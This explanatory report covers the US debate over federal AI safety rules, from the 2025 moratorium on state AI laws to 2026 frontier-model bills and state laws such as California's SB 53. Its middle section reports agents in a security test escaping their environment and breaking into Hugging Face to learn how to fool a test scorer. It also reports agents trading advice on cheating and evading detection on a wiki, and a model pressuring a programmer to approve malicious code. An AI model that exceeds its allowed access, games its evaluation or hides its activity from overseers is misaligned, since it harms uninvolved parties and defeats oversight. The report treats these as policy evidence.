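# Federal AI Safety Standards in the United States after the 2025 Moratorium Fight

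## What was the 2025 moratorium fight, and what has been proposed instead?

Federal AI safety standards would be nationwide rules on how companies develop, test and release AI systems. Congress has passed no general law of this kind for the most capable systems, and state legislatures have written most of the country's AI law. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House, the AI industry and the states have argued over whether the federal government should stop states from writing such laws and what it should require of AI companies.

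In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Donald Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it that summer by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to revive it through a defense bill that autumn, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026, attention moved to what federal rules should contain. Members of both parties published proposals, most aimed at frontier models, a small class of very powerful systems.

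### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and the minimum wage illustrates the forms it can take. Federal law requires most employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour. Many states require more, and a worker covered by both laws gets the higher amount, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page. The federal figure is therefore a floor that states may go above but not below. If Congress instead forbade states to require more than $7.25, that figure would be a ceiling.

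In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress distinguishes preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends state authority and needs no federal standard in its place. The think tank is liberal and opposed the ban, but the distinction does not depend on that position.

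Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed how Congress dealt with earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that when it overrides state laws, it typically sets a federal rule in their place. In their example of a single state provoking Congress to act, Vermont passed a 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a bill that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal labeling standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins also point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. If that is right, a ban on state AI laws without such a scheme was open to legal challenge as well as unusual.

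### The ban in the budget bill

The House passed the budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems and included the moratorium. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). The bill defined automated decision systems broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision, so a program that ranks job applicants would have counted.

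The House text made two main exceptions. A state could keep a law whose primary purpose and effect was to ease the adoption of AI, as long as the law placed no burdens on AI that comparable software did not also bear. A state could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

The moratorium would have blocked existing state AI laws as well as future ones. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* put the number of state AI bills enacted or pending at about 1,000. Far fewer had become law, and most of those had little to do with how companies build advanced models. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising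 or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had enacted a comprehensive law with significant duties for developers.

The moratorium offered almost nothing in place of these laws. The $500 million was for the government's own computers and imposed no duties on AI companies. A year later, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, was arguing for a federal framework and wrote that the ban would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*).

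The Senate could not simply adopt the House text because Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore linked the ban to federal spending. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Inside Global Tech (2025) explained that the link to spending helped the ban get a favorable ruling from the parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules.

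For weeks, it was unclear how much money a state would lose by defying the ban. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD, a $42.45 billion program, and Cruz's critics read his wording as a threat to the whole sum. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian would allow the ban only if its conditions applied to the $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). By then, a nationwide prohibition had shrunk to a condition on a fairly modest grant. But Cruz's version was harsher than the House's in one respect, because it had dropped the exception for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress warned that this could have affected a Utah statute on AI-generated child abuse imagery.

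Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the colleague Cruz most needed to win over. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on a person's name, voice and likeness. The exemption applied only if such laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

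That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* why the condition mattered. The ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could well find that burden disproportionate. The exemption would then not protect the law Blackburn wanted to save. Companies could probably also raise the question in court themselves whenever a state tried to enforce such a law.

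Blackburn withdrew the next day. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. With Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, she offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without the moratorium.

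The margin makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz voted to strike the ban after his deal collapsed, but said the compromise would have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed with it. Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media had campaigned against the ban, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press). The Center for American Progress blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the contortions required to fit the ban into reconciliation. The vote is good evidence that senators would not accept this particular ban, but much weaker evidence that 99 of them wanted the states left free to regulate AI.

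### Who stood where

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and that China would gain from the delay. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and named two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, among its backers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had also expressed support for taking AI regulation away from the states.

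Smaller companies also complained about the cost of varied state laws. The Center for American Progress said this concern might have some basis but argued that the largest firms stood to gain at least as much from a ban. Conflict between state laws was still mostly a prediction in 2025. In September, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos had not arrived, though they thought it could.

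The opposition crossed party lines, with 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress", as Cantwell put it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Their reasons differed. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the Republican governors, defended states' right to govern themselves. Cantwell spoke of protecting consumers from harms such as robocalls and deepfakes. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the ban would leave AI companies with "no rules and no accountability".

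They agreed that Congress had passed little of its own. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that the states, not Congress, had acted on deepfakes and children's safety. This is an objection to banning state laws without a federal law to replace them, so a federal law with real duties would at least partly answer it.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of the ban soon looked for another bill to attach it to. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass, and Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Sacks led the push. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025) named Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that wanted a preemptive federal standard, and described resistance from members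 of the defense committees in both chambers. On December 2 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

Two days later, it was still unclear what text the provision would have contained, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The Bloomberg story mentions that some drafts on Capitol Hill would have replaced state law with a narrow set of federal standards. This already departed from the summer's position, which had offered no federal standards.

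On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" rather than 50 discordant state regimes. It singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump argued might force AI models to produce false results.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one works through lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

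- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allows, which brought back the lever Cruz had tried in the summer.
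- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation for a uniform federal framework, but not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The child-safety exception addressed one of the main complaints from the summer's moratorium fight.

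The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. The other agencies missed the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Frontier models and the turn to federal rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Most bills define one by the amount of computation used to train it, counted in arithmetic operations. Computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can count it before the model is tested.

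Very few companies train such models. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that research and data centers cost a great deal up front, while each additional customer costs relatively little to serve, which favors large firms that sell nationwide. Some proposals narrow the group further by revenue. The main safety duties in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft, would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

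The scope is narrow because the sponsors are concerned with rare but very large harms, such as a model helping a novice build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack, and the most capable models are the most likely to cause them. A narrow scope also suits the division of labor between Washington and the states. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal rules strongest for model development, because it is a national industry and affects national security, and weaker for uses of AI in areas that states have long regulated, such as housing and education. The moratorium did not make this distinction and covered résumé filters as well as frontier models.

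The narrower approach gained momentum in 2026. Bullock dates the change to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and computer security. Officials who had dismissed warnings about national security risks began to discuss oversight, and the White House ordered a voluntary program to test frontier models before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos had led her to sponsor the Great American AI Act with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium.

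Seven weeks after releasing that draft, the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a product of the broader framework. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main federal proposals.

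| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Status | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in the Senate | Federal evaluation of advanced models before deployment |
| Great American AI Act | June 4, 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), Franklin (R), Houchin (R), Peters (D) and Subramanyam (D) | Discussion draft | Federal duties for frontier developers, with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development |
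| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | The same six representatives | Referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee | The frontier-model parts of the June draft as a separate bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | November 2026 | Rep. Trahan (D) | Proposed changes | Trahan's rewrite of parts of the July bill |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Outline | A separate bipartisan plan for federal AI safety rules |
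| Senate talks | September 2026 | Senate negotiators | Talks, not a bill | Negotiations over federal AI legislation |

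## Why do advocates want binding federal rules, and what do opponents answer?

People who want binding federal rules for frontier models include consumer advocates, AI safety researchers and members of both parties. They fear different things, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. The most capable models can now harm people and companies that have no dealings with the developer.
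2. Developers gain from moving fast and do not bear the full cost of an accident.
3. Developers mostly write their own safety rules.
4. Outsiders cannot check whether developers follow those rules.
5. Only a law can bind every developer.

If all of this is true, company promises will not be enough, and Congress should set rules backed by penalties. Before 2026, the claim about harm to outsiders rested largely on forecasts. Between April and September 2026, advocates gained real cases to cite.

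### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to more than 50 organizations, most of which build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

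Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so outside testing matters. The best available check is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that had early access to the model. Its testers built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

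These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it network access. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. If LeCun is right, Mythos was a smaller advance than Anthropic suggested, but the danger to outsiders is more widespread, because more people can obtain such models.

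Anthropic and the institute reported what a model can do when someone directs it, but did not establish how often people will do so. Neither described an attack on a real victim.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, a test at OpenAI had real victims. The company was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. The models were running as agents, meaning they pursued a task through many steps without a person directing each one. They got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

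Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the technical account of the damage that OpenAI later published. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service. Within OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The reported harm is serious but far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

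Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. Forlini (2026) gives this chronology in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and also covers a 91-page analysis by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

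OpenAI had missed chances to stop them. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff on call that day decided the test could continue.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access, affecting three organizations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Meta reported that a model assigned to hack a fictitious company had instead broken into a real one with the same name. Both companies traced the failures to a contractor that had mistakenly left internet access open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). In a separate UK government test, an Anthropic model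 created online profiles to pressure a volunteer programmer to approve malicious code, but the programmer refused.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures from two labs do not establish an industry pattern, and later cases are still too few to show how often such incidents happen. But Anthropic ran so many tests that even this low rate resulted in three break-ins.

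On September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported another case for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to trade advice on cheating and avoiding detection. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Independent researchers found the activity while searching the web for signs of misbehaving agents. OpenAI then confirmed the incident, but it disputes a King's College London security researcher's description of the tampering as hacking.

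People also disagree about how to interpret such events. OpenAI had told its models to do as well as possible on a hacking test, and a critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that people who use words like "rogue" are mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy. OpenAI's findings partly support this view, since its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results in unintended ways. The distinction makes little difference to the companies whose systems the agents entered. OpenAI had not authorized the break-in at Hugging Face and took a week to discover it.

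### What insiders have said

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was promoting the company for money.

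Several colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop", and Trump called the issue a "hoax".

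VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models but conceded that these insiders' warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate such a number. The warnings are good evidence of what informed people believe, which makes it hard to dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

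Unnamed people inside or close to OpenAI made narrower claims that an investigator could check. Two told Reuters that officials had known about the German wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Four said that attempts to widen the company's inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI replied that it was false that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited an employee's remark to Time magazine that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a full list (Blumenthal (2026)). These accounts matter more for legislation than the extinction forecasts, because a duty to report incidents would settle most of the disputed points in them.

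### Would voluntary measures be enough?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research center at Georgetown University, blamed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on speed, saying the companies were "not taking the time to do things well". Developers bear some of the consequences of such incidents. OpenAI paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra, while Anthropic halted its security tests. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. But Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to contain and investigate the attack.

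House Speaker Mike Johnson answers that the companies can restrain themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to find a way to slow development if progress becomes too rapid. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request but kept developing AI. They may want a rule that binds their competitors too, or they may have endorsed the request only for good publicity.

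Advocates have good evidence that developers write many of their own rules, but they sometimes overstate the point. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events and that it was drafting its own framework. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, says that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. European law is stricter, giving developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki incident. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused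 to answer.

Outsiders have been able to check some of what developers do, but in two recent cases they needed the developer's permission. The UK institute tested Mythos, and METR and Redwood learned a great deal about the OpenAI agents from about 1,300 transcripts. METR called that access "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI limited the review to roughly one week of activity and gave three researchers a few days in its offices. The review did not cover a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR must weigh how hard they press against the risk of losing access next time. Representative Greg Casar also asked for the agents' logs, and complained in a second letter that OpenAI had not released them (Casar (2026)).

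State investigators can subpoena a company that refuses to cooperate, but only after they learn that something has happened. Hugging Face found its own intruders, and independent researchers looking for rogue agents could find the wiki activity because it was on a public site. Stated accurately, the advocates' claim is that outsiders can verify a developer's conduct only when the developer agrees or a failure has already become visible.

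Within the United States, only law can bind every developer, because a company can decline to join a voluntary agreement or leave it later. Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium in 2025, wants the industry to write its own rules first, but even he thinks Congress could put some of them into law so that violators face consequences. But American law cannot bind every developer in the world. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in hacking ability. Federal rules could slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities and make American companies handle them more carefully, but could not stop those capabilities from spreading.

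### The letter to the Senate

On September 16, eight days after Coxon resigned, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and included several AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it. The signatories asked for three things as a minimum:

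- **Standards set by government.** Federal law should empower the government, rather than AI companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- **Independent audits.** Outside evaluation should be compulsory, and should cover models before companies deploy them internally as well as before public release.
- **A federal floor.** States should keep the right to go further than Congress does.

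The summer's events most directly support the demand for audits, because much of what the public knows about those events comes from the developers' own reports, and METR and Redwood reviewed the Hugging Face attack under terms OpenAI set. The incidents have little bearing on the demand for a floor, which is a judgment about federalism. The signatories did not say what the standards would require developers to do, how safe a model would have to be, or which agency would decide. Someone could accept that voluntary measures have failed and still doubt that the government knows enough to write good standards.

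### Existing law, and rules that age

In September Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He has a point, since the attorneys general did not need a new statute to open their inquiries, and Blumenthal himself wrote that the break-ins could be a federal crime. In June the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which shows how broadly the government can apply existing powers.

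Existing law works best after a harm, when there is a victim and someone to blame. Even then, it fits these incidents awkwardly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers knowing or intentional break-ins, and OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing. Federal law also does not require companies to disclose that they have lost control of a model. A review of the Great American AI Act by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, argues that light but settled rules would serve companies better than ad hoc decisions made under improvised powers, because companies could know in advance what they must do. The objection remains a strong warning against duplicating laws on fraud or hacking, but it does not answer the case for prevention and disclosure.

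Another worry is that Congress will write rules for outdated technology. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. According to Silicon Canals, the bill's July 13 draft defined a covered incident as one that happens outside structured testing. Within three weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents that all happened during testing, so the draft's emergency powers might not have applied to any of them. Safety tests also become outdated quickly. Mythos could not complete the second UK simulation in April, but a newer version had done so by mid-May.

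Legislators can reduce the risk of rules becoming obsolete by putting general duties in the statute and leaving the details to an agency that can revise them. The Great American AI Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, suggest updates to key definitions, and most of the act's major provisions would expire after three years. But an agency with broad discretion can misuse it, and Cato argues that a three-year limit would leave companies unsure whether the rules will last. The risk of obsolescence is a stronger reason to keep particular tests out of the law than to have no law.

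### Cost and the advantage of size

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to raise their valuations and invite regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. Cato raises a related concern about the June draft's system of licensed private auditors, since businesses covered by a licensing scheme often end up influencing it.

The sponsors' main answer to the incumbency objection is the $500 million revenue threshold, which protects start-ups but does not equalize the burden among companies above it. Cato's review mentions compliance costs but does not estimate them, and the budget it gives, $100 million a year for CAISI, is government spending. The draft calls for two outside audits a year. If each cost $2.5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company just over the threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, while a company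 with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent. The objection is therefore weak when applied to small firms but stronger for mid-sized developers trying to catch up with the leaders.

Some supporters of open models add that restrictions can hinder the people responding to attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack in July, usage restrictions on commercial models blocked part of the work, and its team switched to an open-weight model, according to The Record. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no company would solve AI safety by working in secret and called for broad access to AI for defenders (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual filters. The episode counts against rules that would push developers to lock down their models for everyone, but not against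 requiring audits or incident reports, which would give outsiders more information.

### Competition with China

Johnson's main objection is that the United States "will lose our edge to China" if it stops developing AI. This danger is real if the lead is short. In hacking ability, open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A rule that held back every new model for three months could use up half of such a lead or more.

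But Johnson was speaking about a moratorium on development, which the coalition did not ask for. Publishing a safety plan or reporting a break-in doesn't have to delay a model, and auditors can do much of their work while training continues. Developers already delay models when they think safety requires it. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after announcing it would hold the model back.

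Poor security also puts the American lead at risk. OpenAI's agents accidentally gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and a foreign intelligence service would try to do the same deliberately. Rules requiring developers to protect their systems better could help preserve the lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against long waits for government approval before release, but a much weaker one against the rest of the advocates' program.

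### Free speech

A law that makes a company publish its views on risk compels it to speak, which can violate the First Amendment. Cato said free expression was an issue in the June draft that deserved closer study. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial advertising. Courts have been less willing to let states require companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

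Supporters of federal rules can reply that AI safety reports deal with a product's technical properties, not contested political ideas. This reply is convincing when a developer must report a fact, such as that its agents broke into another company's servers. It is weaker when a developer must publish an assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, because experts disagree sharply about that and the developer may not want to describe the risk in the government's terms. Congress could lower the legal risk by asking for test results and descriptions of safeguards instead of opinions about the future.

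## What do AI developers already have to do?

State laws already impose some AI-specific duties on frontier developers in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, under which companies may let it test new models before release. A federal law would either replace the state duties or add to them.

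### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before the other two. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), the vetoed bill would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board. SB 53 mostly concerns what companies disclose and contains none of those provisions.

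The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Its definition of catastrophic risk, summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the later FRONTIER Act. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

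Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the company, according to the National Law Review. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a frontier AI framework, which it must review every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the framework must cover, including how the company protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it responds to incidents.

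A large developer must also follow the framework it has published. Before 2026, several companies had voluntarily written safety policies of this kind, but they could abandon them without breaking any AI law.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, since a powerful model can cause harm before its public release. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, so the public can read a company's safety plan but not these reports.

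*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this approach (Ziosi 2026). Lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to give officials evidence that can help them write better rules later. By this reasoning, the law should be judged partly by how much officials learn from it. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers required transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

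### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Legislators in both states borrowed heavily from California's law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

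| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same two documents | The same two documents |
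| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |
| Penalties and enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, in a suit by the attorney general | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
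| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The 72-hour deadline in Illinois comes from the bill as legislators passed it, as summarized in *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. If a company discovered a reportable incident on a Monday morning, it would have to tell Illinois by Thursday morning but would have until the Tuesday 15 days later to tell California, unless the danger was imminent. A developer could satisfy both states by always meeting the earlier deadline.

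Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the Illinois law adds to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as largely harmonized and, in practice, a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. For frontier models, the second description fits better. Illinois adds a duty to audit but does not forbid anything California requires. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a large developer could not easily avoid them. People in other states can also read the framework a company publishes for California.

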